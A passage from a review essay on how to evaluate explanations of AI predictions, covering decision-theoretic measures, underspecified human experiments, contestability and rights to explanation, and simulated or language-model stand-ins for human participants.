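Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that the explanation let people check the AI's recommendation in five of the tasks, and people and the AI achieved complementary performance in all five. Complementary performance occurred in only three of the other 24 tasks, and it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed. In Bansal and colleagues' tasks, for instance, the AI's recommendation and confidence were enough to produce it without an explanation.

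The match is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations knowing how the experiments had turned out, and some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they put the written arguments for LSAT answers among the explanations that people can't check, although readers can test these arguments against the question. Two tasks with questions about long texts fall on opposite sides of the table, apparently because one of them let people question the AI. A stronger test would have people rate how easy the explanations are to check before anyone sees the results.

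Guo and colleagues reply that verification is necessary only for people who know nothing about the cases or the AI. Others can compare even an explanation that doesn't prove the answer with their own knowledge. A doctor who sees that a model relied on a mark outside the lungs has a reason to doubt its diagnosis, but still doesn't know what is wrong with the patient. How much this helps depends on whether the doctor's knowledge is accurate and which mistakes the doctor would otherwise make.

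The two positions are closer than they seem, since Fok and Weld also treat verifiability as a matter of degree and use a similar lung example. But Fok and Weld set a higher standard, complementary performance, which requires a person and an AI together to do better than either alone. Guo and colleagues count any improvement over people who have the AI's output. In the biopsy example, they would count the gain from 0.56 to 0.58 as a success even if the AI alone would have scored 0.60.

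Researchers still disagree about how often people can use an explanation that doesn't settle the answer. The experiments so far support Fok and Weld when the explanation is a list of features. The clinicians who saw heatmaps of bones had the medical knowledge to reject the biased ratings, but the heatmaps did little to help them do so. Similar past cases with known outcomes worked better in Chen, Liao and colleagues' study, although they only suggested whether the AI was right.

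### What participants have to know

Measuring people against an ideal reasoner is fair only if they have the information the reasoner uses. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) require this of any experiment that claims people decided badly. Participants must know the possible actions and states, how the researchers will score their choices, and enough about the cases to work out the best choice in principle.

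*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), a preprint, illustrates the problem with an imaginary study of flight bookings. Participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is delayed or pass up one that isn't. They see an AI's prediction and its confidence, but the researchers don't tell them how often flights are delayed or exactly what the confidence score means. Participants who also see LIME explanations follow the AI's wrong advice more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

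Hullman and colleagues object that even a perfect reasoner could not have known when to follow the AI. The study can show that explanations made people follow wrong advice more often, but not that people used their information badly. Following an AI that is usually right can be the best choice even in a case where it is wrong. Fok and Weld make the same point about two identical loan applications. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the same reliance on the AI is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other under the usual definition. They would ask whether the loan officer had good reason to expect the AI to do better than the officer.

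When participants do have enough information, researchers can look for the cause of a poor result. A doctor might misjudge how common a disease is, misread the explanation, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or reach the right conclusion and still choose the wrong action. Each error needs a different remedy. Asking people for their probability estimates as well as their decisions helps researchers tell these errors apart, provided the scoring rewards honest estimates.

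Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions with AI, published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a correct answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of these gave participants enough information in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions. Only seven of the 39 analysed decisions with the same scoring rule they used to reward participants. Bansal and colleagues, for example, compared average accuracy but paid bonuses for passing a threshold, which gave participants who could no longer reach it less reason to try hard.

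These requirements are strict, and a loan officer has no written scoring rule. Hullman and colleagues reply that researchers who don't meet the requirements can still compare groups and estimate an explanation's effect, but can't call the decisions biased. If participants bring their own knowledge, researchers can record their unaided judgments and include them in the information available to the ideal reasoner. But a well-defined experiment can also be unrealistic, and Hullman and colleagues accept that applying its results outside the laboratory will always be a leap of faith.

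### When nobody agrees on the score

All these calculations depend on the utility, so the same file could make a task look promising or pointless. Doctors may disagree about the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. In the invented example, skipping the biopsy scored 0.5, and the theoretic value was 0.12. If skipping it scored 0.2, because missing the disease was very dangerous, the value would fall to 0.04. The value would be 0.03 at a score of 0.8, and zero at 0.95, since even strong signs would not justify a biopsy.

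Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of scoring rules. A choice between two actions depends on a threshold, the probability above which the person should act. The researcher can calculate the gain at every threshold and report the lowest gain. If one source of information is at least as good as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for every decision about that state.

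This approach is more useful for comparing explanations than for deciding whether a task has potential. At extreme thresholds, the best action is usually the same for everyone, so the lowest gain will be zero or close to it unless the researcher first excludes implausible values. In many comparisons, neither explanation will be better at every threshold, because one is better at low thresholds and the other at high ones. Hullman concedes in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that researchers still have to choose a decision problem and that the choice is subjective. The advantage is that others can see the choice and dispute it.

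Using a range of thresholds doesn't help if the score leaves out something important, and Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such gaps were the reason for having explanations. An explanation that exposes a form of unfairness may score no higher for doing so if the bank's utility function doesn't account for that unfairness.

A reader of Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* described an AI that correctly advises a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. The explanation reveals that the department mistreats women, and she enrols out of indignation. If the score measures only expected regret, the explanation made her decision worse. Yet she learned something that mattered to her, and she may have had good reason to act on it.

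Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the decision problem is wrong. In the earlier version of their paper, Guo and colleagues mention similar limits, such as decisions that depend on personal values or investments in unusual start-ups, for which past data may be a poor guide. They leave the role of explanations in such cases to future work. This is reasonable for a method meant to test claims about better decisions, but it means a low value on one task can't show that an explanation is worthless.

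### Explanations for the people being judged

So far the person using the explanation has been the one who makes the decision. A refused loan applicant has different aims, such as getting the loan next time (recourse) or showing that the refusal was a mistake (contestation).

Decision theory can partly cover both. A refused applicant can appeal or not, and the unknown state is whether the refusal was wrong. An explanation is valuable if it leads people to appeal against more mistaken refusals without wasting effort on sound ones. But testing this requires establishing which refusals were mistakes, and the bank's repayment records can't show that.

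The usual explanations may not help much with an appeal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider an applicant whose LIME explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This makes little sense, so the model probably contains an error. But the error may concern slightly different applicants, and her own refusal could still be correct. They argue that counterfactuals and anchors have the same weakness.

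Freiesleben and colleagues propose three stronger grounds for overturning a refusal. In the loan example, other equally accurate models might approve the applicant, the file might contain a wrong fact that changed the outcome, or the bank might have ignored a fact that would reverse the decision. A misrecorded income would be a better basis for an appeal than a perfect SHAP chart. They argue that European data protection law already gives people some rights to this evidence.

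*Beyond Explanation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 168 court cases about algorithmic decisions. Success in holding an institution to account was strongly associated with access to evidence but not with the quality of the explanation. The paper acknowledges that cases that reach court are not typical, and people with strong cases may also be better at obtaining evidence. It recommends letting people test how changes to their case would affect the outcome. This is a counterfactual explanation under the applicant's control, so the finding does not count against every kind of explanation.

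Other defences of explanation don't depend on winning an appeal. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases that right on people's interest in representing themselves to powerful institutions they can't avoid. People need to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and challenge mistakes. The paper's examples include schoolteachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs partly because of a model that nobody could explain to them. Even if the firing decisions had been more accurate, the remaining teachers would not have learned from them how to keep their jobs.

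Vredenburgh defends a right mainly to an explanation of the rules and how they work across the population, with free expert help in understanding them. A feature attribution for one decision would not be enough. Researchers could evaluate explanations of the rules by testing whether people can plan under the rules and find mistakes, which is closer to a test of understanding than to a comparison of the institution's decisions.

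Philosophers have offered other reasons for giving explanations. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right on trust between companies and the people whose data they use. In Seth Lazar's view, as summarised in MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them. Opaque systems can make this impossible even if they make good decisions.

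Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, disagree, arguing that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reports the related objection that a right to explanation would demand more transparency from algorithms than society expects of public policy, service industries or even good science. Critics of the right deny that an institution always wrongs people by withholding explanations, but they can still accept that explanations are useful.

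The respect an explanation shows is the hardest part of its value to fit into a decision study. In *AI and the Value of Explanations*, Robinson (2024) accepts that explanations from banks, hospitals and governments matter mostly because they help people understand, challenge and improve decisions. But he argues that in end-of-life care, giving an explanation also shows respect for the patient as a person. A family could reasonably want to know why doctors had stopped a treatment even if the answer could no longer change anything.

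## Cheaper tests built around the real decision

In the 2024 fraud study, the analysts reviewed 500 payments for each explanation method. At that rate, a retailer comparing ten methods would need 5,000 reviews from three analysts who also have other work. Researchers have therefore tried to build tests that keep the structure of the decision but take less effort to run, so that they can discard weak explanations before asking experts to evaluate the rest.

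Such a screening test can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose two of the retailer's ten explanations would help the analysts, and the test passes 80 percent of the helpful ones and 30 percent of the others (the numbers are invented). On average, the analysts then see four explanations instead of ten, and 1.6 of the four are helpful, which doubles the helpful share from 20 to 40 percent. But the test also discards a fifth of the helpful explanations, and nobody learns that they would have helped because the analysts never see them.

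### An algorithm in the user's place

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replace the participant with a machine-learning model, which they call an agent. The method works as follows:

1. Define the use case: the past cases, the type of model to explain, and a question with a known right answer, such as whether a borrower repaid.
2. For each case, collect everything the user would see on the screen, including the explanation.
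3. Train one agent per explanation to answer the question from this information, and another agent that gets no explanation.
4. Test the agents on new cases and compare their accuracy.

If an agent predicts repayment no better with a SHAP chart than with the loan file and risk estimate alone, the chart probably contains little that would help a loan officer.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. The first was Hase and Bansal's test of predicting a model's output from income records. In the second, people saw a piece of furniture with a model's price for it, and said whether the model would price a longer one higher. In the third, people judged whether a model's training data contained a fault. The researchers ran their own Mechanical Turk experiments for the last two tasks, with 20 people in each arm. The table gives the agents' accuracy with the largest amount of data tried.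 A GAM is a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

| Task | Help | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Longer furniture | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Faulty data | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |
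| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

LIME was much better than SHAP for the furniture question and much worse for finding faulty data, and the agents got both results right. The furniture result makes sense because LIME's weights estimate how the price changes as the length changes. A positive SHAP score means the item's current length adds to its price, but a longer item wouldn't necessarily cost more.

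The researchers also used the agents to help design the experiment. In the third task, the fault was that someone had filled in missing ages with the average. Agents that saw ten cases or fewer at a time found this harder to detect, so they showed people plots of 1,000 cases.

Small differences between agents did not hold for people. On the furniture question, the SHAP agent beat the agent without an explanation by about five points, but people with SHAP did seven points worse than people without it. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to rely only on large differences. The large differences they found came from tasks in which the explanation almost reveals the answer. The LIME agent was right 93 percent of the time after only four furniture examples. They also limited the furniture to two measurements after pilot participants struggled with three or more, which removed a difficulty that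 could have made people perform differently from the agents.

The agent's accuracy measures information content, or how well an algorithm can learn the right answer from what is on the screen. This differs from the ideal reasoner's score in Guo and colleagues' framework, because an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation calculated from the file and the output. An agent has to learn from a limited number of examples, and an explanation can make the useful pattern easier to find.

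Unlike a loan officer, though, the agent processes every number it receives, never gets tired and has no opinion of the AI. Its accuracy can't show whether the officer would read the chart, find it too much effort to check, or trust it too much. A more complicated explanation may improve the agent's score while overwhelming a person. The method also doesn't measure faithfulness, since an explanation that misdescribes the model can still help the agent find the right answer. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend checking faithfulness separately.

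### Simulating the fraud analysts

None of those three tasks involved deciding whether to follow an AI's advice. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, applied the method to the 2024 fraud study, where analysts did make that decision. They trained each agent to predict fraud using 1,000 payments, then tested it on the 500 payments that the analysts had seen in the corresponding arm. The agents learned which payments were fraudulent but had no information about the analysts' decisions.

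The table gives percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. The analysts' figure for the score alone is slightly higher than the 8.9 percent in the original study, probably because the two teams prepared the data differently.

| Shown with the payment data | Retailer's model alone | Agent | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
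| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

No explanation significantly reduced the agents' regret compared with the score alone, and the same was true for the analysts. Martin and colleagues consider this initial evidence for simulating a study first. The evidence is weak because two imprecise tests can easily both find no significant effect. The 90 percent confidence interval for the agent without an explanation runs from 4.7 to 12.7 percent, so the simulation could have missed even a large benefit from an explanation.

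They also point out that both the agents and the analysts did worse with LIME than with the other two methods. But each arm had different payments, and the retailer's model, which doesn't use explanations, also did worst on the payments in the LIME arm. The four arms rank in the same order by the agents' regret as by the model's. The simplest explanation is that some arms had harder payments than others.

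The agents predicted the analysts' decisions on individual payments modestly well. Given one payment that an analyst called fraudulent and one that the analyst didn't, the agent rated the first as riskier 68 to 73 percent of the time. The retailer's score did about as well, at 70 to 73 percent, so simulating the analysts didn't improve predictions for individual payments.

A stronger test would use the simulation to predict which explanation will help, and then try that explanation on analysts. Martin and colleagues went partway by training agents on the score and explanation without the payment data. Regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2 percent instead of 7.1) but rose to 9.7 percent with SHAP and 15.2 percent with LIME. They suggest that analysts might save time by looking at only the six features in a TreeInterpreter or SHAP explanation. They interviewed the analysts about which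 features matter but did not test the idea in a user study. The obvious risk is that analysts who can't see the rest of the payment can't notice what the model overlooked.

### Different jobs need different explanations

Testing LIME against SHAP shows which did better but not why, so the result is little help with the next task. Another approach is to find out which properties of an explanation matter for which task. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to learn something close to this from their matrix of tasks and methods, and Doshi-Velez worked on both of the following studies.

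In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues argue that no single standard defines a good explanation, because people want explanations for different purposes. They asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investing experience to rate how important twelve criteria were for purposes such as supporting a decision or auditing a model. On a scale from 1 to 5, completeness, which means covering everything the AI uses, averaged 4.28 for auditing and 3.34 for supporting a decision. The top criterion for supporting a decision was how well the explanation conveys the AI's uncertainty.

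In forward simulation, people only have to predict the AI's output. They don't need to know when the AI is likely to be wrong, so the task can't show whether an explanation conveys this. Liao and colleagues suggest asking people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain. A loan officer could do this in a few seconds per case, and it is much closer to the judgment that protects against overreliance. They offer the idea as speculation and did not test it.

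The experts' ratings depended on the purpose but not significantly on whether the AI helped with loans, hiring, medicine, investments or criminal justice. If that is right, one simplified task could serve several professions. But the survey had only about seven experts for each application, so it could have missed real differences. Its bigger weakness is that it collected opinions about imagined situations. For example, compactness ranked near the bottom, although information overload may have kept people from noticing the odd apartments in the pricing experiment.

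Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, used simulated users to predict which properties would matter, then tested the predictions on people. They compared feature attributions with different properties. Some were as faithful as possible. Others were sparse, meaning that most of the weights were zero, or robust, meaning that similar cases got similar explanations, or both. They measured the lack of robustness as

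max ‖w − w′‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where x and x′ are two similar cases, w and w′ are their explanations, and the maximum is over all cases close to x. If two nearly identical loan applicants get very different charts, this number is large.

Their simulated user was a small decision tree that learned from ten examples. To make it more like a person, they limited it to two levels of questions and rounded the numbers it received. In one version, it could use only the two largest weights when predicting an output, as a person in a hurry might. The simulations led to three predictions:

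- To find out whether a decision relied on a forbidden feature, people need faithful explanations, because even a small weight on that feature matters.
- To say how a change to the input would affect the output, people need robust explanations, which show the broad trend.
- To predict the output, people do equally well with faithful and sparse explanations, but under time pressure they do best with sparse ones.

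The researchers recruited 287 people online to treat imaginary aliens, and analysed the 156 who passed the comprehension checks. As predicted, faithful explanations were clearly best for finding the forbidden feature, the task most like a real job, in this case a compliance officer's. The other results were weaker. Under time pressure, none of the predicted differences was significant. The simulations had predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Among all participants, 7 of these were significant, and no significant result contradicted a prediction.

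Among the better-performing half of each group, 13 of the 17 differences were significant. Nofshin and colleagues conclude that the simulation describes people who work out how to use the explanation. That seems plausible, since many scores were close to either perfect or guessing. But the median group had only ten people, so this analysis typically compares about five people with five others. Selecting the best performers also reduces the spread within each group, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The researchers had also chosen test questions on which the simulated user did well with the favoured explanation and badly with the others.

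A prediction can also be correct for the wrong reason. Robust explanations were expected to help with changed inputs by showing the general trend, but some participants who saw them ignored them and worked out good rules from the practice examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that people find an explanation easier to ignore when it never changes, which leaves them free to study the examples.

### Matching papers to reviewers

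A simplified task with real people can show whether they read an explanation and how they interpret it, which no decision tree can. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) built such a task for scientific peer review. Conference organisers must find suitable reviewers for each submitted paper. A model scores how similar each candidate's past work is to the paper, and an organiser chooses from the top candidates. In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, 20 percent of organisers in one field found these scores of little or no use.

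Nihar Shah, an expert on peer review, helped design the substitute task. Participants read a short summary and had three minutes to decide which of three news articles it described. A model gave each article a similarity score. The article with the highest score was the correct answer on all 4 easy questions. On the 12 hard questions, where all three articles covered similar events, it was correct only a third of the time, no better than guessing.

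The researchers divided the 271 participants into five groups. One saw only the scores, and the others also saw highlighted text in the articles. In one group, SHAP highlighted the words that had raised or lowered the score. In another, a program called BERTSum highlighted the sentences that best summarised each article. The last two groups had highlighters designed for the task, which marked the article sentences most similar to each sentence of the summary, based on shared wording in one group and on meaning in the other.

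| Shown with the scores | Correct on hard questions | Seconds per hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 46.6% | 41.7 |
| SHAP | 35.2% | faster than with scores alone |
| BERTSum | 36.7% | 48.9 |
| Sentences with similar meaning | 58.6% | 32.9 |

The highlighter based on shared wording also made people significantly more accurate. SHAP and BERTSum made them significantly less accurate, yet most people in every group said the highlights helped. The fraud analysts' opinions also didn't match their performance, but without such a clear loss of accuracy.

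In one question about a volcano in Chile, only the right article mentioned rising rivers. Both special highlighters marked that passage clearly, while SHAP and BERTSum did not. SHAP shows why the model gave an article its score, which is of little use when the score is no better than a guess. The special highlighters showed people where to check the summary against the article, so their success fits Fok and Weld's theory that help works when it makes an answer easier to verify. But these highlighters don't explain the model. The experiment supports giving people relevant information, and it counts against assuming that the model's reasons are that information.

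The task may have favoured the special highlighters. To make sure that only one article was right, the researchers added a detail to the summary that appeared only in that article. A program that looks for similar sentences is well suited to finding such a detail. In real peer review, a new paper isn't a summary of its reviewer's earlier work, and several reviewers may suit it equally well. Chen and Talwalkar write that the group planned to test the method in more realistic peer-review settings. Until someone does, the result is a good reason to try these highlighters with conference organisers, but it doesn't guarantee that they will help.

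### Language models as participants

Chen and Johnson's method needs a new agent for each explanation, and Kim's needed hundreds of people. A large language model can read the same instructions as a human participant and answer immediately. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven language models to repeat an experiment in which people had rated two kinds of explanation and predicted an app's output, such as whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. This reproduced most of the original conclusions, though the results varied with the model and with whether it could see its earlier answers.

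That was a single study of ratings and predictions. *ConSim* (2025) cites it as evidence that conclusions from simulated users tend to match those from people, and uses language models to test explanations on a much larger scale. It also says that simulated users don't replace studies with real people.

Kenny and colleagues ran a broader test, with 14 language models and adaptations of five experiments. They measured how closely the models' rankings of the explanations matched people's, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The average was 0.65 overall and ranged from 0.51, for people's willingness to follow advice on getting a loan, to 0.76, for their interest in a recommended film.

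One of the five was Chen, Liao and colleagues' study of reliance, in which people judged incomes best with similar past cases, second best with no AI, and worst with feature weights. All 14 models' rankings correlated positively with this order, and four matched it exactly. With only three items, however, half of all possible orders give a positive correlation. Nine models scored 0.5, which means they swapped two neighbouring items. Swapping the last two hardly matters, because people's results with no AI and with feature weights differed by only half a point. But if a model swapped the first two, a researcher relying on it would have rejected the one kind of help that worked.

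Kenny and colleagues made the income task their main result because, on the study's other task, which used biographies, the language models were already so accurate without help that explanations could improve their accuracy only slightly. This problem will be common as language models improve, because researchers can't learn how people depend on an AI from a participant that doesn't need it.

Kenny and colleagues explain when a stand-in will get the order right even if its scores are wrong. If μ₁ and μ₂ are people's average results with two explanations, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the model's errors in estimating them, the order is safe whenever

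|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

A language model that overestimates people's results can still rank two kinds of explanation correctly. People's results with similar cases and with feature weights as explanations were 10.5 points apart, so the model's estimates could be well off without reversing the ranking. But explanations usually add little to the AI's output, so the differences researchers most need to detect are often small. Kenny and colleagues recommend language models for comparing very different kinds of explanation, as a supplement to studies with people.

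Simulated participants can also be too alike. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, a language model playing the participants gave about eight answers for each text, and 95.3 percent of its answers matched the most common one for that text. Such a group can't show differences like those seen with LIME and the furniture, where some people learned to use the explanation and others didn't.

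The most direct test of simulated reliance did not involve explanations. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compares language models' choices with those of people in an earlier experiment, who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. For college mathematics, people relied on 90 percent of confidently worded answers and 15 percent of hesitant ones. One small language model relied on 95 percent of the confident answers and 83 percent of the hesitant ones, and another relied on none.

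Wang and Hu also tested larger models with a different way of recording the choice. The best model's reliance rates were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects such as mathematics and law were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have been off by only 4.6. Another model ranked the situations much as people did, with a correlation of 0.87, but its reliance rates were off by 31 points on average. These were open models well behind the best available in 2026, so newer ones may do better. Wang and Hu conclude that the models they tested can't replace measurements of human reliance.

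A simulation that ranks explanations correctly but gets the rates wrong may be enough to choose which explanations to try on people, but a bank needs accurate rates too. In the loan example at the start, the explanation helped only if the AI was right more than 80 percent of the time. If a simulated officer gained 15 points where the AI was right and lost 15 where it was wrong, the simulation would have the direction of both effects right but would put the break-even point at 50 percent. A bank whose AI was right 70 percent of the time would then introduce an explanation that made its officers' decisions worse.
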